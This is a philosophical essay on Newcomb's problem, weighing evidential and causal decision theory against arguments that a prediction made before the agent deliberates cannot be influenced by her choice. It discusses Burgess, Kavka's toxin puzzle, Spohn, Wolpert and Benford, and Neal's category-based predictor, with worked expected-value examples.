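Some of Gardner's readers hoped to change their minds after the predictor had made its prediction. One defence of this plan appeals to free will. On this view, if a predictor can forecast an agent's choice better than chance however hard she tries to prevent it, she has no free choice, and it is pointless to ask what she should choose. If she does have a free choice, her past does not bind her, so she can cooperate with everyone for years, acquire a cooperator's profile, and defect at the last minute. On this view, then, either she has no decision to make or she should take both boxes.

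This equates freedom with statistical independence from one's past. Neal uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which doesn't require indeterminism, and in that sense people are often both free and predictable. A lifelong vegetarian's friends can safely bet that she won't order the steak, but she is still free and able to order it.

Someone may prefer the stricter sense, in which a free choice has no connection with the chooser's profile. But the agent then has to ask whether she is free in that sense, and feeling free is little evidence that she is. Let x be her probability that her choice has no connection with her profile, and suppose that the table above applies otherwise. The gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) is then (1 − x) × 0.784. EDT recommends one-boxing as long as the gap is above 0.001, so it recommends two-boxing only if x is greater than 99.87%.

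A defender of the switch can answer that the agent should plan only for the case in which she is free. If her choice is already determined, nothing she thinks about it matters, and if it is not, two-boxing is better by $1,000. But this assumes that an act matters only through its effects. A follower of EDT would say that if her choice follows from her profile, it is excellent evidence about what is in the box, and that she has no reason to ignore it. The appeal to freedom therefore relies on the causal argument for two-boxing and does not provide an evidential one.

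Waiting until the last moment doesn't break the correlation between choice and prediction either, unless the predictor is bad at forecasting people who wait. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment each time and often as randomly as possible. Each time, a message in the opaque box from "Professor Laplace" has shown that the professor predicted the choice correctly. Leslie remarks that the grounds for opening both boxes could seem as strong as ever, which is true if those grounds are causal. But after twenty thousand correct predictions, the chooser should expect the next late decision to be evidence about what the box contains.

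### A capacity that outlasts the data

Pierre-Normand replies to hypericin that a person's rational character is a standing capacity, which she exercises in her present deliberation, rather than an event that ended when the predictor stopped collecting data. If you heard someone speak fluent French last year, you can expect grammatical French from her today, even though your data included none of today's sentences, because you observed an ability that she still has. A mood or a passing impulse would be different, since it might be over by the time she chose. For Pierre-Normand, the date on which the data stopped is irrelevant, and what matters is whether the thing the predictor tracked is separable from the agent's reasoning.

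The date of the record does matter a little, but only because an older record leaves more time for abilities to fade and people to change. Suppose that one person in twenty switches from one kind of profile to the other each year. The gap of 0.784 then shrinks by a tenth for each year between the record and the choice. After ten years it is about 0.27, which is still worth about $270,000 in expectation to a one-boxer. It takes more than sixty years to fall below 0.001.

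In the French example, a speaker's fluency is a reason to expect grammatical sentences, but not any particular sentence. Similarly, evidence that someone reasons well, such as a high score on a reasoning test, isn't enough to predict whether she will take one box or two, because good reasoners do both. The predictor needs evidence of which choice her reasoning tends to lead to, which it might find in what she has written about decision theory or in how she has handled similar choices.

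Pierre-Normand's other analogy is with chess. Chess engines rate a player's accuracy by how closely the player's moves match the engine's top choices. The better the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen plays, the more often he chooses the move that the engine Stockfish ranks highest, and he can become less predictable only by playing worse. Stockfish can predict his moves from the position, without monitoring him during the game, if it is strong enough at chess. Pierre-Normand thinks the agent in Newcomb's problem likewise cannot escape the prediction by reasoning better, because better reasoning brings her closer to what the predictor expects.

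An engine that considers only the position picks the same top move for everyone, so a predictor that worked this way would make the same prediction for every player. Nobody's choice would then be evidence about the prediction. If the predictor always forecast one-boxing, the million would always be there, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Such a predictor also couldn't be right about both one-boxers and two-boxers. For that it would need information about the individual player, such as a human opponent gets from studying Carlsen's games.

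The analogy also depends on there being a best move on which good reasoners converge, but it doesn't establish which move that is. If that move is two-boxing, good reasoners would be predictable two-boxers and would each receive $1,000, so the predictability of good reasoning is compatible with either answer to the problem.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

A predictor that is right 99% of the time is wrong about one player in a hundred. Pierre-Normand does not think the agent can exploit these errors, because any deliberate attempt to do something the profile doesn't cover would itself use the reasoning that the profile covers. On this view, the errors come from outside rational agency, for instance from distraction, confusion or accident.

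An accuracy of 99% does not establish that, because it limits how many errors there are but not what kind they are. In the table, where the predictor is less accurate, 1,080 predictions are wrong, and only 90 of those errors come from slips by people whose conclusion matched their profile. The other 990 involve people who reasoned their way to a conclusion that their record did not suggest and then acted on it. A 99% predictor's few errors could also be of this second kind. For example, someone might read a good argument for the first time, change her mind and prove the forecast wrong, without being confused or acting by accident.

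Pierre-Normand's claim that the errors are of no use to the agent is better supported. In the table, 495 people had a one-boxing profile, reasoned their way to taking both boxes and left with $1,001,000. But 4,455 others also reasoned their way to taking both boxes and left with $1,000. Someone who has just been convinced by the case for two-boxing can't know which group she is in. She would be entitled to some optimism only if she knew that the predictor does badly with people convinced in her particular way.

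The companion thread allows for such people. Pierre-Normand takes up J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a putt and says "I could have made that". The golfer had the skill, and neither the green nor the wind was to blame, but the golfer exercised it badly this time. Pierre-Normand locates freedom in this difference between having a capacity and exercising it well. If someone can have a capacity and still exercise it badly, then even a complete record of her capacity does not settle how she will use it today.

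How much would that help a two-boxer? Let a be the probability that deliberation matches the profile, and b the probability that the act follows deliberation. With the two kinds of profile equally common, the gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) is

(2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

which is 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.784, for the numbers in the table. Suppose that people are much more changeable than that, so that their deliberation matches their profile only 60% of the time. The gap falls to about 0.2, and EDT still prefers one-boxing, at $598,000 against $403,000. It recommends two boxes only if a is within about a twentieth of a percentage point of one half, in which case the record would be nearly worthless and the predictor would hardly deserve the name.

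So the standing-capacity reply defeats the evidential version of hypericin's argument, but it doesn't show that the agent should take one box. A lasting capacity that shapes both the record and the choice is a common cause, and a follower of CDT can accept the whole reply and still take both boxes. Pierre-Normand argues that one-boxing is rational because the agent cannot screen off the prediction. That argument requires either EDT or a reason to think her deliberation affects what is in the box.

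### Whether deliberation is upstream of the prediction

Pierre-Normand does offer such a reason. The companion thread uses a general account of how reasons cause things to argue that the agent's deliberation is "genuinely causally upstream of the predictor's action".

The account is a response to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that reasons are causally redundant. He reasoned that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that mental states depend on physical ones, so a person's brain state is enough to produce her act and her reasons add nothing. Pierre-Normand accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The laws of physics determine which brain state comes next, but that state amounts to a particular decision because the previous state embodied grounds for that decision. The thread illustrates this with a chess computer, whose electronics fully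 account for each step from one voltage to the next. Engines running on quite different chips would still arrive at the same bishop move, and they share the stage that the calculation has reached, not anything electrical.

If reasons are causes, then the agent's deliberation causes her act, and a predictor who responds to her way of reasoning is responding to something real. It does not follow that what she thinks today influenced a prediction made last week. "Deliberation" can refer to her capacity to deliberate or to a particular use of it. The capacity helped cause the prediction, because it existed beforehand and shaped the record the predictor read, but today's thinking came too late to influence it.

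After the predictor has filled the box, a friend might show the agent an argument she has never seen, and it might change her mind. That would change the outcome of her deliberation without changing what is in the box.

The thread's distinction between an agent and her circumstances does not close this gap. A bus that has already left is one of the agent's circumstances, and she has to plan around it. According to Pierre-Normand, both hard determinists, who think that nobody is free because the past settles everything, and libertarians, who think that a free agent must break away from that past, mistakenly treat a person's character as a circumstance of this kind, when it is what she plans with. This is a fair complaint against step 4 of the temporal cutoff argument, which treats the agent's way of reasoning as if it existed only in the record. However, Pierre-Normand also says that being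 past is what makes something a fixed circumstance. The record, the prediction and the filling of the box are all past, so whether the box contains the million is as fixed as the bus's departure, which supports two-boxing.

Viger and colleagues have a more developed version of the idea. They say that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions have to cohere over time, and that a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball, which has already left the club. But a golfer with a sore shoulder who decides to skip it for that reason will keep hitting bad shots, because the two halves of a swing are not independent. Similarly, they argue, the interview and the choice belong to one process, and only someone disposed to follow through will look to Cassandra like a one-boxer.

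The comparison works for the golfer with the sore shoulder because she makes her plan before she swings, so the plan can spoil her swing before she hits the ball. A golfer startled by a shout just after impact can stop her swing without changing where the ball lands. An agent who starts to think about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them is like the startled golfer. An agent who could commit herself before the predictor collected its data would be like the golfer with the sore shoulder, but she would be making a different decision.

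Viger and colleagues grant that the final choice does not put the million in the box. But they argue that if a contestant who took one box and won the million had taken both, she would have had a different psychology all along, Cassandra would have noticed, and the box would have been empty. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it supposes a change in the present and reasons back to a change in the past. David Lewis held that we normally keep the past fixed in such cases, so she would have left with $1,001,000. Viger and colleagues object that Cassandra would then have been wrong, contrary to her stipulated success rate. But a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so a two-boxer can reply that this contestant would have been one of the exceptions if she had taken both boxes.

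They also describe a variant in which the $1,000 sits in a box whose lid is connected to a trap door. Lifting the lid makes the million drop out of reach 99% of the time. They suspect few two-boxers would be tempted to lift it, and they think the real problem resembles this one more than two-boxers admit. Few would certainly be tempted, because lifting the lid causes the loss. CDT recommends leaving the $1,000 alone in this variant, so a two-boxer who does so has conceded nothing about Newcomb's problem.

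In a more useful case, a contestant falls ill just before the show and is replaced by a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, since the friend's decision is independent of the process that filled them. They object that, under the standard argument, the original contestant should do the same. A follower of EDT can make the same objection, because the contestant's choice is evidence about what is in the box and the friend's is not. A follower of CDT replies that neither of them can affect what is in the box, and that the contestant's only disadvantage is that she can expect worse news.

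Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to derive one-boxing from CDT using what the paper calls reflexive decision models. These include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions, whereas an ordinary model includes only the actions and their results. As Viger and colleagues explain it, Spohn places the decision at the time of the interview. The decision then comes before the prediction and is a common cause of the prediction and the act, so the agent's awareness of her intention can't screen it off. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to say someone had decided all along without ever reflecting on the matter, and calls this the one weak part of the account. Viger and colleagues suggest treating the interview as the first stage of a longer decision process.

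Neal's objection to both accounts is that people can reconsider a view and arrive at a quite different one. This is a strong objection to putting the whole decision at the interview, but a weaker one against Viger and colleagues, who expect contestants to change their minds, perhaps several times, and say only that Cassandra can foresee where they will end up. But foreseeing a change of mind does not make it happen any earlier. If the agent reverses her view after the boxes are full, calling the reversal a later stage of one process does not make it a cause of an earlier stage.

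### When the prediction comes after the choice

The temporal cutoff argument assumes that it matters that the prediction comes first. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that it doesn't. They give the two sides of the debate the names Fearful, who takes one box, and Realist, who takes both, and represent each side's reasoning as a way of breaking down the joint probability of the act A and the prediction S:

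Fearful: P(A, S) = P(A) × P(S | A)

Realist: P(A, S) = P(S) × P(A | S)

Both equations are true of any two variables. Fearful and Realist disagree about which factor the predictor fixes and which the agent chooses. Fearful thinks the predictor fixes P(S | A), its accuracy, and the agent is free to choose P(A), so she should make one-boxing certain. Realist thinks the predictor fixes only P(S), and the agent is free to choose P(A | S). Since she doesn't know the prediction, she chooses the same probabilities whether it was S1 or S2, and she does best to make two-boxing certain.

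Wolpert and Benford prove that these powers are incompatible. Let R be the predictor's accuracy and z the probability that she takes one box. The odds of one-boxing to two-boxing are Rz to (1 − R)(1 − z) if the prediction was S1, and (1 − R)z to R(1 − z) if it was S2. If her choice is independent of the prediction, these odds are equal:

Rz / ((1 − R)(1 − z)) = (1 − R)z / (R(1 − z))

Cancelling z and 1 − z leaves R² = (1 − R)², so R must be one half. The cancellation fails only if z is 0 or 1, because one of the cancelled factors is then zero. An agent who might make either choice therefore cannot choose independently of a predictor that is better than chance, whether its accuracy is 51% or 99%. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem isn't properly posed, because it doesn't specify which of the two games the agent is playing. They say the problem has a single correct answer once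 the game is specified.

Neal rejects this diagnosis. If an agent's choice is probabilistically independent of the prediction, the predictor has no skill, and the predictor's skill is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. So Realist's game is not a second reading of that problem. Two-boxers don't need it either, because they can accept all of Fearful's probabilities and still hold that the act has no effect on the prediction.

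Neal seems right about causal decision theorists, but Realist is a good portrait of someone who offers the evidential version of the temporal cutoff argument. This person says that her choice is independent of the prediction because the prediction is finished and she is free. The proof shows that she can't say this and also accept that the predictor's accuracy applies to her.

Wolpert and Benford infer from the absence of a time variable in their equations that the paradox would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, and even if the predictor watched the agent choose. In the reversed story, Fearful worries that the predictor can see the choice clearly, while Realist believes that the agent can hide it so completely that the predictor has to guess. This version makes it much easier to see that the two are making different assumptions, and that Realist's is a strange one to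 make about a predictor with a good record.

The reversal doesn't change EDT's advice, which depends only on the probabilities, but it can change CDT's. In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom points out that if the predictor moves second, after observing what the agent did, her choice certainly does determine what is in the box. If such an observer is right 90% of the time, CDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, the same figures that EDT gives for an ordinary predictor of that accuracy. In Bostrom's puzzle, an agent who leans towards two boxes has reason to think that the predictor will move after her, which makes CDT favour one box, while an agent who leans towards one box has reason to think that it has already moved, which makes CDT favour two.

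The CDT argument for two-boxing requires only that the act have no effect on the prediction, and an early prediction is just one way to guarantee that. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) says that the prediction could take place during or after the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it, and credits the point to Nozick. Suppose the agent's profile was sealed last year. The day after she chooses, the predictor opens the file, works out its forecast without checking what she did, and pays her the million if it forecasts that she left the $1,000. CDT recommends taking the $1,000 and EDT recommends leaving it, just as they would if the predictor had opened the file before she chose. If the predictor looked at what she did instead of opening the file, both theories would recommend leaving the $1,000.

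## A brain scan taken hours before the choice

*Newcomb's paradox complete solution*, a post on LessWrong, sets the cutoff at noon, when a predictor called Omega scans the agent's brain. She chooses between the boxes at six. Omega fills the opaque box according to whether the scan suggests that she will take one box or two. The scan may contain traces of her thoughts before noon, but her later thoughts can't affect it.

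The post argues that she really has two decisions to make, one about the state of her brain at noon and one about the boxes at six. What she should do depends on which of them she controls:

| | She can't act against her noon state | She can act against it |
|---|---|---|
| She can't change her state before noon | She has nothing to decide | Take both boxes |
| She can change her state before noon | Adopt a one-boxing state and take one box | Adopt a one-boxing state and take both boxes |

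The post's author thinks people probably belong in the bottom left cell. A commenter replies that most causal decision theorists already hold something like this view, since they recommend taking both boxes but committing to one box beforehand if there is still time. The commenter adds that a follower of EDT would take one box at six anyway, because the choice is still evidence about the scan.

The table omits someone who could act against her noon state but probably won't. If nine in ten people choose at six as their noon state suggested, each person's choice is good evidence about what Omega saw, even if they all could have chosen otherwise.

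### Burgess's two stages

The published argument closest to the temporal cutoff argument is in Simon Burgess's *The Newcomb problem* (2004), which divides the problem at the moment when the predictor finishes gathering information. Burgess argues that the agent should commit to one-boxing before that moment, while she can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and should take both boxes after it, when she no longer can.

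Burgess follows Eells in treating Newcomb's problem as a common cause problem. The common cause is the state of the agent's brain at the time of the scan, which influences both the prediction and her later decision. In the smoking case, the common cause is Susan's lesion, which she could never do anything about. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes Burgess as saying that Newcomb's problem is distinctive because the agent can influence the common cause, and that all she has to do is commit to one box.

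Burgess and the temporal cutoff argument both separate thinking done before noon from thinking done after it. According to the temporal cutoff argument, the later thinking has no connection with the data. Burgess needs only the weaker claim that it can't influence the data, and accepts that the brain state behind the scan result also helped to produce the decision.

### Evidence the agent has and evidence she would have

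Burgess also argues that the evidence favors taking two boxes at six, which sounds like the evidential version of the temporal cutoff argument. His claim depends on distinguishing a "conventional" expected outcome, which uses only the evidence the agent has while deliberating, from a "conditional evidence" expected outcome, which uses evidence she would have only if she performed the act.

Suppose that at three o'clock she thinks the million has a 0.5 probability of being there. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. By five she is leaning towards one box. She takes this as a sign of what the scan showed and raises the probability to 0.8, so the values are $800,000 and $801,000. If she had leaned the other way and lowered it to 0.2, they would have been $200,000 and $201,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at each point, even though her evidence changes.

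For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, EDT's expected outcomes are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Both are of the conditional evidence kind. The first is what she should expect if she has learned that she took one box, and the second if she has learned that she took both, but at five o'clock she has learned neither. Burgess grants that this kind of expected outcome is good for one-boxing and not so good for two-boxing, but denies that it should guide her.

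A follower of EDT can reply that she can know what her act would indicate before she acts. A patient may know before a test result arrives that a positive result would mean a 90% chance of infection. Similarly, the agent already has the predictor's record at five o'clock, and it supports a probability of 0.9 for the million if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Burgess's comparison favors two boxes because it uses a single probability of the million for both acts, and whether the agent should do that is the point in dispute.

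Burgess has a reason for using a single probability. Vishal Johnson's slides on Newcomb's paradox quote Burgess as saying that the causal relationships behind the two kinds of probability run in opposite directions. A patient considering an antibiotic also imagines evidence that she doesn't yet have, that she has swallowed it. Nobody objects, because swallowing it would help cause her recovery. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would be reasoning backwards from her act to the brain state that helped produce it.

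This is a respectable reason, but a causal one. The conventional expected outcomes in the example are the same as CDT's, and a follower of EDT will deny that the direction of causation matters. So Burgess's advice for six o'clock belongs with the causal argument for two-boxing. It doesn't remove the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing.

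### The toxin puzzle

The advice for the hours before noon raises a separate difficulty, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka had already described in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). In his example, a billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and if she forms the intention, she will be paid hours before she is due to drink it.

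She can't get the money by planning to change her mind after collecting it, because if that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. Her son suggests that she sign an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favorite political party if she fails to drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

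Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, so a person can't form one on command any more than she can believe whatever she likes. The million-dollar prize gives the agent a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it.

In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) concludes from each puzzle that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Before noon, intending to take one box helps get the million into the box, but at six, taking one box only costs her $1,000.

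This is a good description of Newcomb's problem as a follower of CDT sees it, but a follower of EDT sees an important difference between the puzzles. Kavka's agent remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that earlier participants won only when they went on to drink. Instead, a private investigator finds that she is the first to receive the offer or, in Kavka's alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Either way, drinking the toxin is no sign that she has the money. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is usually a sign that the money is there, which gives a follower of EDT a reason to do it.

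### Reading an intention and predicting an act

Kavka's scanner also detects only what the agent intends at midnight, and the billionaire doesn't care what she does the next day, whereas Omega is trying to predict what the agent will do at six. She can sincerely intend at noon to take one box and still be the kind of person who will change her mind by then.

Suppose that 1,000 people sincerely intend at noon to take one box, and that 100 of them will waver during the afternoon and take both. If the scanner reads only intentions, the million goes in the box for all 1,000. An agent who knows this, and who at six remembers her noon intention with practical certainty, can infer that the million is there. That intention is the only fact the scanner used, so it screens off her choice from the contents of the box. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends taking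 both boxes.

Now suppose that the scanner also picks up signs of wavering, and that it leaves the box empty for 50 of the 100 waverers. All 900 people who take one box find the million, compared with 50 of the 100 who take both. Even if the agent remembers her intention perfectly, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $501,000. More generally, if the scanner catches a fraction w of the waverers and never mistakes a steady person for one, two-boxing is worth

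$1,001,000 − w × $1,000,000

so EDT recommends one box as soon as the scanner catches more than one waverer in a thousand.

So a follower of EDT may have the same trouble as Kavka's agent. If the scanner reads only intentions, she can foresee at noon that she will have reason to take both boxes at six, which makes it hard to intend to take one. If the scanner also responds to how steadily she keeps her intentions, she expects to have a reason to take one box at six, and that reason can support her intention.

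The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised a variant that goes further, letting the agent look inside the opaque box before she decides about the $1,000. If she sees the million, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $1,000 too. But a good predictor would expect someone who reasons this way to take both boxes, and would probably have left the opaque one empty. Viger and colleagues object that the variant doesn't fit the predictor's stipulated accuracy, because a player could look first and then do the opposite of the prediction. If such players are rare, as they would have to be, Viger and colleagues still recommend leaving the $1,000, because that policy is the most likely to get the million put in the box.

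### Committing at noon

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* defends the principle that a person cannot intend now to do something later if she believes that she will then have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it. A follower of CDT who knows the timetable foresees that she will take both boxes at six and believes that she will have no such reason to take only one, so the principle implies that she can't sincerely commit at noon to taking one box.

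Spohn reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of decisions. A woman may sincerely decide to marry her fiancé and decide two weeks later not to, and an observer can truthfully say that she decided twice. But she could not have expected the second decision when she made the first, because anyone who expects to decide the same question again admits that she hasn't decided it yet.

This is a serious problem for Burgess's advice, because someone who accepts both halves of it expects to decide again at six. She can follow the first half only if she doesn't know about the second, forgets it or stops believing it. She might still be better off if she were committed, but she can't become committed just by noticing that.

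Slezak makes a harsher criticism, that Burgess is trying to trick the predictor by separating the commitment from the choice. Slezak compares the agent to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. The criticism is right when applied to a deliberate plan to commit and then switch. A sincere one-boxer can expect $900,000 from a predictor that is right 90% of the time. An agent who plans to switch would have to fool the predictor at least 89.9% of the time to do as well, and even if she always fooled it, she would get only $1,000 more than a one-boxer who always found the million.

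Slezak then argues that the scanned brain state can't both cause the prediction and be the one that matters for the decision. On this view, the state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which comes after the prediction. This argument requires too much of a predictor. Forecasts generally rely on earlier states that tend to lead to later ones, and a predictor can be right 90% of the time even if the brain state at noon sometimes doesn't lead to the expected choice at six.

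In the noon version, as the post describes it, the agent is free to bind herself before the scan, which Kavka's contract forbids the toxin drinker to do. She could sign an agreement at eleven o'clock to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. At six, two-boxing would then leave her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, so CDT would recommend one box. She could foresee this at noon and sincerely intend to take one. If she did as she intended, she would not have to pay the friend.

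A promise to herself might also work. Kavka remarks that it would help only those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Such a person would have to value keeping her word more than $1,000, which is less strange than valuing it more than avoiding a day of agony. But both devices give her a new reason to take one box at six by changing what she stands to gain and lose, so they don't show that she should take one box in the original problem.

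### Spohn's early decision

Spohn thinks a follower of CDT can manage without such devices. He applies the same reflexive models to both puzzles, and in the toxin puzzle the result depends on when the agent decides. If she decides only when she is in front of the glass, the scan is already over and she should refuse to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The money is worth more to her than a day's health, so she should decide to drink. The next day she drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

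The same point applies to a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route unrelated to smoking. Spohn says that a rational person should then not have the desire, and therefore should not smoke, although smoking would not harm her.

Spohn and Burgess therefore agree about the time before noon but disagree about six o'clock. For Spohn, an agent who is decided refuses to reconsider and does not even think that she might, so she has no further decision to make. Decision theorists call it resolute choice when an agent sticks to a plan that she would not adopt afresh at the time of acting, and sophisticated choice when she adopts only plans that she expects to carry out. Spohn suggests that reflexive models can combine elements of both.

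The early decision is attractive because it alone among these proposals gets a follower of CDT the million without a bond or a trick. But it doesn't settle what she should do if she is undecided again at six, perhaps because she was less resolute than she thought or because a friend phoned at four with an argument. She is then like the person who decides in front of the glass, who by Spohn's own account should choose the dominant act.

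### Hearing about the problem after the scan

Suppose instead that Omega scans the agent at noon during a routine medical examination, and that she doesn't learn about the boxes until five. She had no chance to commit before the scan, so only the second half of Burgess's advice applies to her, and she should take both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box, as long as Omega is good at predicting people who hear about the problem late. Unlike the agent who remembers her intention, she had none at noon, and she may not know what the scan showed.

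Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers it when she deliberates. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. The comparison suits an agent who sees the answer to Newcomb's problem at once. It is less convincing for one who thinks hard for an hour, since the question about polar bears takes no work and hardly anyone gets a different answer. Her existing beliefs and habits may well lead her to a conclusion about the boxes, but she still has to reach it by deliberating.

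Viger and colleagues would say that her choice has to cohere with the psychology Omega scanned, just as a golfer's follow-through belongs with the rest of the swing. They point out that political opinions cluster, so a person with left-wing views will probably support gun registration. They also argue that it would be irrational for a committed one-boxer to become a two-boxer at the last instant, because the change would be inconsistent with her psychological history.

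This argument has some force against an agent who knew the whole timetable at noon. She knew then that the box would be full by six, so she learns nothing in the afternoon that would justify dropping her plan. It has much less force against someone who first hears about the boxes at five, because she has no plan to drop. Viger and colleagues themselves say that a rational person updates her beliefs to remove contradictions she notices. If she has always valued consistency and also disliked passing up money, she may have to give up one of these attitudes in order to choose, and she can't decide which from coherence alone.

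Neal objects to both accounts because people can reconsider, and Neal's conditions for the problem leave participants free to do so after the prediction. This doesn't make their choices unpredictable, because under the same conditions the predictor's accuracy still applies to a participant however she has deliberated.

 

The choice can remain good evidence of what Omega predicted even when many people change their minds. Suppose that at noon 500 people are disposed to take one box and 500 to take both, and that Omega reads these dispositions perfectly. During the afternoon, 450 of the first group decide to take both boxes, and nobody in the second group switches. Omega is right about only 55% of people, but all 50 who take one box find the million, compared with 450 of the 950 who take both. For an agent who doesn't know her noon disposition, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000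 and two-boxing about $475,000. If nobody had switched, two-boxing would have been worth only $1,000. The switching weakens the evidence, but EDT still recommends taking one box.

### The length of the gap

Slezak proposes a much shorter gap. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. The physiologist Benjamin Libet made this activity famous in experiments on when people decide to move. Slezak suggests connecting the electrodes to a computer that predicts the choice and fills the opaque box during that interval. But a signal that regularly comes before movements doesn't necessarily predict them well, and Newcomb's predictor would also have to tell which of two options a person was about to choose.

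Neal calls a gap of less than half a second "ridiculous", in reply to a later version of the proposal in Slezak's *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013). Neal also criticizes another author's limit of one minute, remarking that if the argument needed so short a limit, the paper would refute itself, since it clearly took longer than a minute to write. The underlying point is that EDT and CDT clearly disagree only if the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box.

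With Slezak's electrodes, nearly all of her deliberation comes before the cutoff, and the half-second that remains is too short for her to weigh anything. If she spends an hour deciding to take one box, that thinking helps to produce the brain activity that makes the computer put the million in. CDT can then recommend reasoning towards one box, because the reasoning has a good effect. The temporal cutoff argument doesn't apply here, because its first step is that the data end before her present deliberation begins.

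Once there is time to deliberate after the cutoff, a longer gap doesn't strengthen the causal argument. The agent can't affect what is already in the boxes, whether she chooses one hour later or six. The evidential link may weaken as people change their minds, but the number of hours is a poor guide to how many will. Someone who spends the afternoon reading about decision theory is more likely to change her mind than someone who sleeps through it.

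Some versions of the problem put the prediction in the remote past, and Viger and colleagues suspect this is meant to make the prediction and the choice seem independent. They reply that even then the predictor must be responding to a chain of causes that ends in the choice, although only the last small part of the chain consists of the player's own thoughts. The choice is therefore still evidence of what was predicted. But such an early prediction does weaken the comparison with a golf swing, because a swing that began before the golfer was born would not be hers. And if Omega had made its forecast a century ago, Burgess's first stage would have ended before the player was alive to make a commitment.

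## A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal's main example is a predictor that uses only which category of people the agent belongs to and how often people in that category take one box. Unlike a brain scan, these data record nothing about how she thinks, even before the cutoff, so if any case suits the temporal cutoff argument, this one should.

The method works because groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything. Neal gives skill at backgammon and fondness for popcorn as examples, and thinks it would be a coincidence if all groups took one box equally often. A broad category such as "graduate student" probably contains many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so the predictor combines several traits to get narrower categories. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain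 larger than 1,300 cubic centimeters, give 16 categories. The traits need not influence anyone's choice. Height has little to do with how people reason about boxes, but it is correlated with sex, which might be relevant.

The predictor also has to find out how often people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable, since people may choose differently when the money is real. Neal's predictor solves this by lying. It tells a sample of people that it can predict them with an accuracy of, say, 0.7, bribes others to say that it predicted them correctly, and counts the sample's choices. If it can't predict those choices that accurately, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims, after which it can tell the truth.

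### Two categories, one accuracy

In Neal's simplest example, 80% of people belong to a larger category, in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a smaller category, in which 55% do. The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most people in a category choose. This would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To get the same accuracy for both, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. For 10,000 people, this gives:

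| | One-boxers | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers | Two-boxers who find the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 400 | 56 | 7,600 | 1,056 |
| Smaller category | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,156 | 8,500 | 1,956 |

The opaque box contains the million for 77% of one-boxers and 23% of two-boxers, so the predictor's accuracy R is 0.77 for both groups. With these categories, no other rule that treats one-boxers and two-boxers equally is more accurate.

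Within each category, however, the predictor has no skill. In the larger one, about 14% of one-boxers and about 14% of two-boxers find the million. In the smaller one, everyone finds it. The predictor does well overall only because most one-boxers come from the smaller category and most two-boxers from the larger one.

### What the agent knows about her category

Suppose the agent knows her category and the predictor's rule. If she belongs to the larger category, the probability of the million is 0.139 whichever act she considers, so one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. If she belongs to the smaller category, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case, because her category and the rule together screen off the prediction from her act. This result does not depend on her deliberation, and it would be the same if she had finished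 deliberating a year before the predictor collected its data.

Neal finds an agent like this in the game show that Viger and colleagues invented. The oracle Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she says yes. Her classmates scoff when another contestant takes one box, and she then takes both and wins $1,000. Although Viger and colleagues make fun of her in the story, Neal points out that she knows what Cassandra asked and what philosophy students tend to choose, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Under EDT, she should take the $1,000.

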